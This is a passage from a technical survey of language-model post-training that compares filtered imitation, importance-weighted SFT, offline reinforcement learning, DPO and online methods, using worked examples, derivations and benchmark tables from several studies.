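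The bound is exact when the new policy equals the reference policy, and it loosens as the two move apart. If the new policy makes a correct answer 1.2 times as likely as the reference policy does, the bound uses 1.18 in place of 1.2, but if it makes the answer five times as likely, the bound uses only 2.6.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever gives it every time. A reference policy pulls each lever equally often. Among its successful pulls, the right lever appears twice as often as the left, so SFT on these pulls learns to choose the right lever two-thirds of the time. Calculating the bound for several policies shows why SFT stops there.

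| Policy | Chance of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After SFT on successes | 67% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A better policy | 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| The best policy | 100% | 1.00 | Minus infinity |

SFT finds the policy with the highest bound, even though better policies exist. The bound heavily penalises any policy that almost never pulls the left lever, because some of the successes came from pulling it.

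Sampling again fixes this. A perfect fit to the successes gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{success} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{success} \mid x)}$$

so every round of sampling and filtering multiplies each answer's probability by its success rate and rescales the results. In the lever problem, the share of right pulls goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. After $k$ rounds, the policy equals the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\log P(\text{success})$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/k$. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

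This argument makes filtered imitation look worse than it sometimes is. The left lever causes trouble only because it is unreliable. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the model fits the data perfectly, one round of filtering and training removes every wrong answer. In practice, models fit the data imperfectly and train on few samples per prompt, so they usually need more rounds.

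*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Negative examples can cause training to fail catastrophically, and leaving them out makes the objective bounded and stable. But it also keeps the policy close to its data, which limits how much the policy can improve before it has to sample again. *Agent Q* (2024), an early project on web-browsing agents, used filtered imitation mostly as a baseline because it tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation and especially in reasoning. Developers now often combine filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. For example, *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-use agents with repeated rounds of SFT on their verified successes, restarting each round from the same base model with all the data collected so far. When these rounds stop producing gains, it adds reinforcement learning to improve the agents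 further.

### Reweighting the old answers

Qin and Springenberg also propose a way to tighten the bound without new samples. Their importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \in D^+}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. A correct answer gets more weight once the model has become more likely to write it. In the lever problem, after the first round of SFT, successful right pulls have a weight of 4/3 and successful left pulls 2/3. The next fit pulls the right lever 80% of the time, exactly what a second round of sampling would have produced. The weights can imitate new samples because they use the reference policy's probabilities, which show how often it tried each lever. Comparing those attempts with the successes reveals the failures that filtering removed.

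The weights are hard to use on long answers because each is a product of one ratio per token. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with robots, where the median product over an attempt was about two trillionths. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 maths and science problems with worked reasoning from a stronger model.

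| Training on the same 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| SFT, made to reason for longer when tested | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| iw-SFT | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers. The theory also doesn't fully cover this experiment. Qin and Springenberg couldn't compute the probabilities the stronger teacher model had assigned to its answers, so they used the student's starting probabilities instead. The weights therefore measure how far the student has moved from its starting point and contain no information about the teacher's discarded failures.

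*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by a different group, found much smaller gains. On six maths benchmarks, iw-SFT raised the average scores of three smaller models by 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 points over plain SFT, and used 16% more GPU time.

Another reweighting method has an equally mixed record. Jiang and colleagues showed that the SFT update resembles reinforcement learning with a larger reward for less probable demonstrations. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) cancels this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, and reports gains several times larger than those of SFT on maths models. But in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, this method did worse than plain SFT on two of the three models tested, by six points on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found it unstable on some tasks.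 Reweighting the demonstrations can help, but so far it isn't a dependable replacement for new samples.

### What offline reinforcement learning found

Robotics researchers had already studied how well training with a supervised loss works on a fixed set of attempts. In their field, offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on recorded attempts and their rewards, and can't make new attempts. The main alternative to imitation is a value-based method, which estimates the future reward each action leads to and favours the action with the highest estimate. Such a method can in principle join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, which researchers call stitching.

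In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches on D4RL, a public collection of simulated robot attempts. Besides plain and filtered imitation, they trained policies to imitate every attempt with its outcome given as an input, much as HIR does. The outcome was either the reward the attempt went on to earn or the goal it reached. At test time, they set this input to a high reward or the desired goal. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to an expert. CQL is a well-known value-based method.

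| Recorded attempts | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | Told the reward | Told the goal | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | – | 10.1 |
| Walking, poor and good attempts | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | – | 77.1 |
| Walking, medium and expert attempts | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | – | 99.1 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| Mazes | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 50.6 |

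Filtered imitation did as well as any other method when the data included many expert attempts. With poorer data, CQL was clearly better. Qin and Springenberg found the same pattern in their own D4RL tests. On the mixture of poor and good attempts, SFT on the best tenth averaged 57.6, compared with 72.6 for CQL. Copying the better attempts more often raised SFT's score to 63.5, and importance weighting raised it to 67.2. On the data with many expert attempts, SFT alone scored 104.2, compared with 101.9 for CQL, and importance weighting did not improve the score.

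Filtering can also remove too much data. One of the kitchen datasets is a small set of human demonstrations that all complete every task. Imitating all of them scored 65.0, while imitating the top tenth scored 4.0.

Telling the policy which goal an attempt had reached worked much better than telling it the reward, probably because a goal carries more information than a number. HIR could use detailed instructions, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the new instruction indicated only whether the answer was right or wrong, so it was closer to a reward than to a goal.

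The table shows CQL's published kitchen and maze scores, but when Emmons and colleagues tried to replicate them, they got only 18.9 and 11.4. Value-based methods may be able to reach higher scores, but supervised methods are easier to get working.

### When does asking for a good outcome work?

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti et al., 2022) analyses policies trained on attempts labelled with their total reward, or return. With unlimited data, the probability that such a policy takes an action is the probability under the policy that produced the attempts, multiplied by how much more likely that action made the requested return. If the requested return is "success", filtered imitation follows the same formula, so with unlimited data the SFT part of HIR would gain nothing from its wrong answers.

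The two methods differ when data is limited, because filtered imitation learns from only a fraction of the attempts, while a conditioned policy can also learn from the poor ones. But the conditioned policy has to represent bad behaviour as well as good, which may require a larger model. This fits both HIR's lead over filtered imitation and Chain of Hindsight's weak results in small models.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the conditioned policy falls short of the best possible expected return, $J^*$, by a limited amount if it is asked for the right return:

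$$J^* - J \;\leq\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+3\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, $\alpha$ is how often the requested return occurs in the data, and $H$ is the number of steps. If each action always has the same result and the best return occurs at all, the policy is optimal given unlimited data.

Text generation meets the first requirement well within a single answer, because adding a token always produces the same longer text. But how an answer is judged can still depend on luck. Suppose a model works out 10% of its problems, getting 90% of those right, and guesses on the rest, getting 10% right. Its successes are then half worked solutions and half lucky guesses. A model that imitates them will guess half the time and get only 50% right, although working out every problem would give 90%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example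 with these proportions, and no choice of requested return helps in it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) is about such failures. Human ratings add more randomness, as do users and software tools that respond unpredictably during a long conversation.

The requirement that good outcomes occur in the data is harder to meet. A model answering multiple-choice questions meets it easily, while FLAN-T5-large sorting words barely meets it. Long answers make it harder still. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 is right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when nothing is random, because the method learns only from the total return, whereas a value-based method can learn from the individual steps.

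They tested this with a simulated point moving across a plane towards a goal in the centre. When they surrounded the goal with a ring of penalties, almost every recorded attempt that reached the goal still had a negative total reward. The conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive total reward, while a value-based method did. But a conditioned policy did best on a pen-turning task with only 25 human demonstrations.

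Choosing what to ask for is easy when answers are only right or wrong. With graded scores, asking for an answer better than any in the data may not work. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance tracks the requested return up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply. Emmons and colleagues couldn't even get returns between those in the data. When the recorded attempts formed a medium group and an expert group, the policy reproduced one or the other, whatever return they asked for. By contrast, DPO in the experiment by Geng and colleagues pushed the number of headings far beyond anything in the training pairs.

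Value-based methods can stitch together parts of different attempts, but this advantage may matter less for text. Two robot attempts can be joined at a position they both pass through. Written answers rarely have such a point, because they are in the same state only while every word so far is identical. To stitch them together, a language model would have to recognise that two differently worded partial solutions are equivalent.

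Value-based training has also been difficult to apply to language models. *Q-SFT*, which attempts it with a supervised loss, describes it as particularly hard to scale for multi-turn tasks. Developers who want more than filtered imitation offers have therefore mostly used DPO, PPO or GRPO.

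## When do on-policy samples and rejected answers add something imitation cannot?

Filtered imitation uses samples from the policy, and offline DPO uses a negative gradient, which pushes down the likelihood of rejected answers, but neither method uses both. In April 2024, Tajwar and colleagues studied the two separately. They found that an offline method that only raises likelihoods can do well if the starting policy already has a good chance of producing high-reward answers. If those answers are unlikely, it helps to sample from the current policy and to push bad answers down, and doing both helps more than doing either alone.

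In most of these tests, "imitation" means training only on the better answers among the starting policy's own samples. The student therefore has no stronger teacher to copy, unlike in the experiments with GPT-4's demonstrations.

### Rewards near and far from the starting policy

The simplest test is a toy problem in which a transformer with 0.9 million parameters learns to write ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 100. Each token's reward depends on its number, and an answer's reward is the average over its tokens. The starting policy's choices centre on token 15. The reward peaks at token 20 in one version of the problem and at token 70 in the other.

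Under the curve that defines the starting policy, token 70 is about a ninth as likely as token 15. If the policy picks its tokens independently, a string of ten 70s is about two billion times less likely than a string of ten 15s. A modest mismatch at each token therefore makes the policy very unlikely to produce the best complete answer.

Tajwar and colleagues compared offline imitation of the best samples with IPO, a method similar to DPO that uses a squared error instead of the logarithm. IPO did better whether the reward peaked near the starting policy or far from it, but its advantage was smaller when the peak was near. In a simpler problem with one-token answers and a nearby peak, imitation did better than IPO. Drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches rarely, though the difference was smaller when the peak was near.

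Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models with artificial rewards based on answer length. In the first test, the reward favoured answers of about 203 tokens, the average in the data, and all the methods performed about equally well. In the second, the reward favoured the shortest possible answer, which the starting policy rarely writes. In the third, they kept this reward but truncated 95% of the answers in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled the policy's own writing.

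| Method | Samples from current policy | Negative gradient | Toy problem, distant peak: reward | Short answers: final length | Short answers, altered data: final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

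Online DPO or IPO came first or tied for first in every column, which is good evidence for combining on-policy samples with rejected answers. The evidence for each alone is weaker. With the unaltered data, offline DPO reached the same one-token answers as online DPO, and on-policy samples only cut the training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. PPO uses both on-policy samples and rejected answers but finished behind offline DPO in both length tests, although the margins of error are as large as the differences. SFT on the preferred answers, which uses neither, did clearly worse than offline DPO whenever the goal was short answers.

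### Covering and seeking

The proposed explanation is that the two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Let $q$ be the ideal policy and $p$ the one in training. SFT on answers drawn from $q$ minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over answers sampled from $q$. It heavily penalises $p$ for giving very low probability to any answer that is likely under $q$, so $p$ spreads out to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over answers sampled from $p$. It penalises $p$ for producing answers that are unlikely under $q$, but only slightly for leaving out some of the good ones. A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so the first objective is described as mode-covering and the second as mode-seeking.

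For a policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every answer, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities as follows, up to a constant that keeps the total at one:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \Delta \log p(y) = \eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \Delta \log p(y) = \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The policy mostly writes C, sometimes A and seldom B. With $\eta = 1$, one step gives these results:

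| Answer | Starting policy | Ideal policy | After one forward step | After one reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 20% | 45% | 35.5% | 38.6% |
| B (good) | 5% | 45% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| C (bad) | 75% | 10% | 54.2% | 53.7% |

Both steps take about 21 points from C. The forward step doubles B's share, because B is furthest below its target. The reverse step gives most of the freed probability to A, which the policy already writes fairly often. With enough steps, both would reach the ideal policy, but developers usually stop training well before that. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reverse KL moves probability between answers faster. In this small case, the reverse step is only slightly faster, and the two steps differ mainly in which good answer gains more.

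DPO doesn't minimise the reverse KL, but some researchers argue that it is mode-seeking too. Its negative gradient takes probability from rejected answers, and that probability goes disproportionately to the answers the policy already favours.

On-policy training helps when good answers are unlikely, but the factor $p(y)$ in the reverse step also means that the model must have a realistic chance of sampling them, much as in the earlier case with four answers. If B started at 0.01% instead of 5%, with C taking up the difference, the forward step would still raise B's log-probability by 0.45, before rescaling, and the reverse step by only 0.001. A demonstration of B teaches the model that answer straight away, while a mode-seeking method would have to sample it first.

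### Real preference data

Two larger experiments gave results in the same direction. The first used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and simulated human preferences, and sampling more often led to higher rewards. The second started from Mistral 7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and used pairs from UltraFeedback, a setup much like Zephyr's. Offline DPO raised the score from a separate reward model far more than SFT on the preferred answers did. Both methods trained on the same preferred answers, so better demonstrations can't explain the gap.

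Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the answers' probabilities. SFT on the preferred answers raised the probability of the rejected ones as well, presumably because the two have much in common. DPO always widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers. With Mistral 7B, it made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while with the smaller model it made both less likely and the freed probability went to answers in neither group.

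They suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because the two answers often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each of the smaller model's pairs consisted of two samples from the same policy. When DPO lowers the probability of both answers, the model shifts probability to text that nobody has labelled, which may be better or worse.

Tajwar and colleagues briefly discuss the finding by Sharma and colleagues that imitating GPT-4 works as well as learning from its feedback. They read it as a case where the reward peaks in a likely region, because GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote the demonstrations. This reading applies their condition loosely, since GPT-4's answers were likely in the training data but not necessarily under the untrained student. The looser version is more useful to a developer, though. Imitation can do well if the available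 answers already lie near the peak of the reward, even if the student would never have written them.

### The same loss with different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only where the answers came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled the answer pairs in four public datasets of summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline and online arms both started from these labels. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the labelled pairs with IPO. The online arm first used them to train a second preference model of the same size, which then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training.

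Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that moves further from that model can score higher simply from being trained harder. The online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was larger on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which if anything favoured the offline policies.

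They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The answers in the offline data are too weak | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
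| The separate preference model ranks answers more accurately | Compare how well policies rank answers with how well they write | The preference model does rank better, but a policy's ranking accuracy doesn't predict its win rate |
| The fault lies in contrasting two answers | Run SFT on the better answer in each pair, online and offline | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

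In the first test, an unshuffled copy of the data would reproduce the online run exactly, so shuffling removes only the match between each pair and the policy that trains on it. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because slight shuffling did no harm.

With the SFT loss, by contrast, imitating the better answers from the shuffled online data worked about as well as imitating them in their original order. Imitation therefore seemed to depend on which answers were in the dataset, not when the student saw them. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer can't obtain this dataset without first doing the online training. But a stronger teacher might supply one just as good, and Sharma and colleagues found imitation sufficient in that situation.

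The second test is also better evidence about DPO-like losses than about imitation. The finished online policy wrote much better answers than the student, yet IPO on pairs of those answers barely improved the student. Comparing two excellent answers gives little information about how to get from poor answers to excellent ones. SFT would have directly raised the probability of the excellent answers, but the main experiments don't include that run.

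The offline arm did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Making the two answers more different did not help by itself. This fits SODA, where the rejected answers came from the untrained student and fresher ones made the results worse.

The experiment doesn't show how much online training would add to a good SFT model. Tang and colleagues only wanted an initial policy that wrote reasonable and varied answers, so they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answer in every pair. That policy left a lot of room for improvement.

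### How fresh do the samples have to be?

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies AI feedback to answers that the policy writes during training, whereas Sharma and colleagues labelled a fixed set of pairs. Tajwar and colleagues list Guo's method among several whose results support combining on-policy samples with a negative gradient.

Constant sampling takes a lot of compute, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much of it is necessary. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a separate copy of the model to write the answers. They updated this copy after every step in online training, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in what they call semi-online training, and never in offline training. They trained one set of models on maths problems with an automatic checker,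 and another on 1,000 real chat prompts with a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval results below and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Steps between updates of the writing copy | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
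| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO tied in maths and each won one of the two chat benchmarks, and both clearly beat offline DPO. The choice between these two quite different losses mattered less than having recent samples. In maths, samples could be up to 100 steps old without visibly hurting results, so many machines could generate answers in parallel. In chat, training became unstable when the model generating the samples was updated only every 100 steps.

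Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers to online and semi-online DPO, but it made no difference in maths. An SFT term is usually added to stop the preferred answers from losing probability, and they think it didn't help because those answers weren't losing much.

The chat gains came with drawbacks. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the policies learned to write them. Training online only on chat prompts also lowered a model's MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, whereas a model trained on chat and maths prompts together scored 57.3.

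The offline method in such studies is usually DPO or a close relative, so they are only indirect evidence about SFT. Beating offline DPO doesn't imply beating SFT on good demonstrations, because offline DPO doesn't always beat that kind of SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been through Meta's own preference training before these experiments began. The experiments show how to get more from a reward model once a developer has one, but not whether better demonstrations would have made the reward model unnecessary.

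### Turning demonstrations into a reward

A more direct test would give imitation and reinforcement learning the same demonstrations. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, did this with 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Tülu and Infinity. In the SFT arm, the student imitated the demonstrations. In the other arm, which they call reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR), the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer earned a reward for resembling the demonstration $y^*$:

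$$r(y) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An answer can therefore score well even if it is worded differently from the demonstration, whereas SFT penalises every departure from the demonstration's wording. The reward is probably poor at checking facts, since "the president is Jacob Zuma" and "the president is Cyril Ramaphosa" are about the same subject.

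The next table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores with a 33-million-parameter embedding model. The last column shows on how many of 18 other benchmarks Wang and colleagues count RLSR ahead of SFT.

| Student | Demonstrations | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR | RLSR ahead of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tülu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 16 |
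| Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Tülu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 9 |

RLSR beat SFT on most of the benchmarks in five of the six cases and tied in the sixth. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, it also led in the sixth case, on 12 of the 18 benchmarks. The embedding model adds a little information, but the small one can't have given a 7-billion-parameter student much knowledge about the world, so the gain must come mostly from how RLSR uses the demonstrations.

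However, many of these wins reflect damage done by SFT. For Llama with the Tülu data, one of RLSR's 12 wins is a tie, and on eight of the other 11 benchmarks SFT lowered the student's score below the base model's. On MMLU, the base model scored 65.4, SFT reduced this to 57.0, and RLSR left it almost unchanged at 65.0. The SFT baseline also looks weak. Wang and colleagues used a single learning rate for SFT on all three students, and their Llama scored 4.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT on the Tülu data. The SFT stage of Tülu 3, which used the same base model and about nine times as many prompts, reached 12.4.

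SFT was far better than RLSR at one thing, teaching the model to follow precise instructions. On IFEval, SFT on the Tülu data raised Llama's score from 18.0 to 58.4, while RLSR raised it only to 20.6. The base model seldom follows such instructions, so its own samples contain little for a reward to reinforce, and a resemblance score may depend little on whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs. Running RLSR after SFT raised the IFEval score further, to 62.7, and this order also beat SFT alone on AlpacaEval in all six cases. These gains are the strongest evidence in the paper that on-policy training can improve a model using demonstrations in ways that SFT does not.

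RLSR changes both the sampling and the loss, so its results don't show which one helped.

### Fresh samples without rejected answers

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the SFT loss and varied the sampling to make reasoning models solve maths problems with fewer tokens. Their method, on-policy SFT, repeats a cycle of filtered imitation. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and the model takes an SFT step on them before writing new ones. They derive the method from GRPO by removing the KL penalty and reward normalisation, and giving a reward of 1 to solutions that pass and 0 to the rest.

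They tested it on two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and average tokens per solution.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| SFT on a fixed set of the model's own short solutions | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |
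| Reinforcement learning with a similar length limit | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT shortened solutions by 70 to 80% with almost no change in accuracy. SFT on a fixed set shortened them much less and made them less accurate. The reinforcement learning method also penalises failed solutions, but that seems not to have helped in this task. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty did harm, because it also falls on correct solutions that run slightly over the limit.

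The fixed set in the table comes from an older method that differs in other ways, so they also ran a closer comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled and filtered solutions exactly as before, but in seven rounds, each producing enough for 50 training steps. The solutions became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially.

Neither arm had an explicit negative gradient, but on-policy sampling supplies one indirectly. When the samples come from the current policy, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is zero, because raising all answers in proportion to how often they appear changes nothing. Subtracting any constant $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the average update as it was:

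$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

If 40% of the samples pass the filter, we can set $b = 0.4$. The right-hand side then raises the likelihood of each solution that passes with a weight of 0.6 and lowers the likelihood of each one that fails with a weight of 0.4, even though we train only on the solutions that pass. The equation doesn't hold for samples from an older policy. This agrees with a proof by Tajwar and colleagues that on-policy methods are mode-seeking even when they only raise likelihoods, while their offline versions are mode-covering.

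Still, the closer comparison is hard to reconcile with other results. The solutions were at most 50 steps old, and Lanchantin and colleagues found no harm in maths from samples up to 100 steps old. One possible reason is that DPO compares two answers of the same age, which partly cancels the pull back towards the older policy, whereas SFT on old answers has nothing to offset that pull. But the pull should slow progress rather than reduce accuracy, since every imitated solution was correct. Tang and colleagues also found that the SFT loss was robust even to thoroughly shuffled data. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues covers one model on one benchmark, so its result may depend on details of their setup.

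### Rejected answers without fresh samples

The delta learning experiments by Geng and colleagues used rejected answers in training but no samples from the student. Preference training on pairs of weak answers improved a stronger student, although imitating the better answer in each pair made it worse.

A model with a single number shows how this can happen. Suppose the quality of a student's answers follows a bell curve with mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of 1, so that $\log \pi_\theta(y) = -(y-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant. SFT on the preferred answer moves $\theta$ in the direction of

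$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi_\theta(y_w) = y_w - \theta$$

and DPO moves it in the direction of

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big] = y_w - y_l$$

If the student is at 6 and the pair has qualities of 3 and 2, the SFT direction is 3 − 6 = −3, so SFT pulls the student down towards the answer it imitates. The DPO direction is 3 − 2 = +1. Because $\theta$ cancels out of it, the student improves no matter how much better it already is than both answers.

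The same cancellation explains why DPO can overshoot. If every pair points the same way, the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, and only the shrinking weight in DPO's gradient slows that growth. This matches the section-heading experiment, where SFT moved the student's heading count towards that of its training data, while DPO pushed it far beyond that of any answer in the pairs.

The argument assumes that whatever makes one weak answer better than another also makes one good answer better than another. That seems plausible for careful reasoning or complete coverage of a question. The assumption would fail if the weaker model's answers were worse only because of gross errors the student never makes. Then the student would have nothing to learn from the pairs, or DPO might exaggerate some incidental difference, as it did with the headings.

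Delta learning also seems to conflict with the finding by Tang and colleagues that pairs work poorly offline unless at least one answer comes from the starting policy. Geng and colleagues still saw gains with pairs written by other models. Their students were about ten times larger than those of Tang and colleagues and had already had extensive instruction training, so they may have been better at picking out a general difference in quality from unfamiliar text. Training students of several sizes on the same off-policy pairs could test this.

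## Why would on-policy training help if sampling adds no new information?

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, online training beat offline training even though both started from the same labelled pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask how that is possible. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's score for a new answer is only an estimate, based on the same pairs, of what people would have preferred, so training the policy directly on those pairs should work at least as well.

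A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this precise. If $H$ stands for people's preferences, $D$ for the pairs collected from them and $R$ for a reward model computed from those pairs, then

$$I(H;R) \leq I(H;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about their source but can't add any. Suppose annotators preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa. The reward model may then give a high score to a new answer that also names him, but nobody has asked a person about the new answer.

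The data processing inequality doesn't apply when new labels come from outside the dataset, for example from a program that checks maths or from GPT-4 judging answers during training. It also limits only the amount of information, and processing can make the same information easier to use. For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but being given the factors saves the work of finding them.

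The usual argument for letting a learner act is that it can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much here, because a language model can't normally delete what it has written.

### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, a separate reward model makes no difference. Direct training can treat the policy as its own reward model, scoring each answer by $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and fit it to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This is DPO without a reference policy. The two-step method fits a separate reward model $\hat r$ with the same loss, then trains a policy to maximize expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are.

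Suppose that reward models and policies can express exactly the same scores. Both fits then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same one, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. Putting this into the second step gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] + \text{entropy}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi(y \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

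The reinforcement learning objective is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training already found, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy. Suppose people choose Ramaphosa over Zuma 73% of the time and there are no other answers. Direct training gives the two answers probabilities of 73% and 27%. The two-step route first learns a reward $r$ that is 1 higher for Ramaphosa, then makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^r$, which gives the same probabilities.

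The proof assumes perfect optimisation in both steps. A second version covers training with a reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO are equivalent if the model can represent the best possible policy. Neither version requires much data or broad coverage. But when data are limited, many reward models fit the pairs equally well and score other answers differently. The theorem then shows that both methods have the same set of best solutions, but not which one each method will find.

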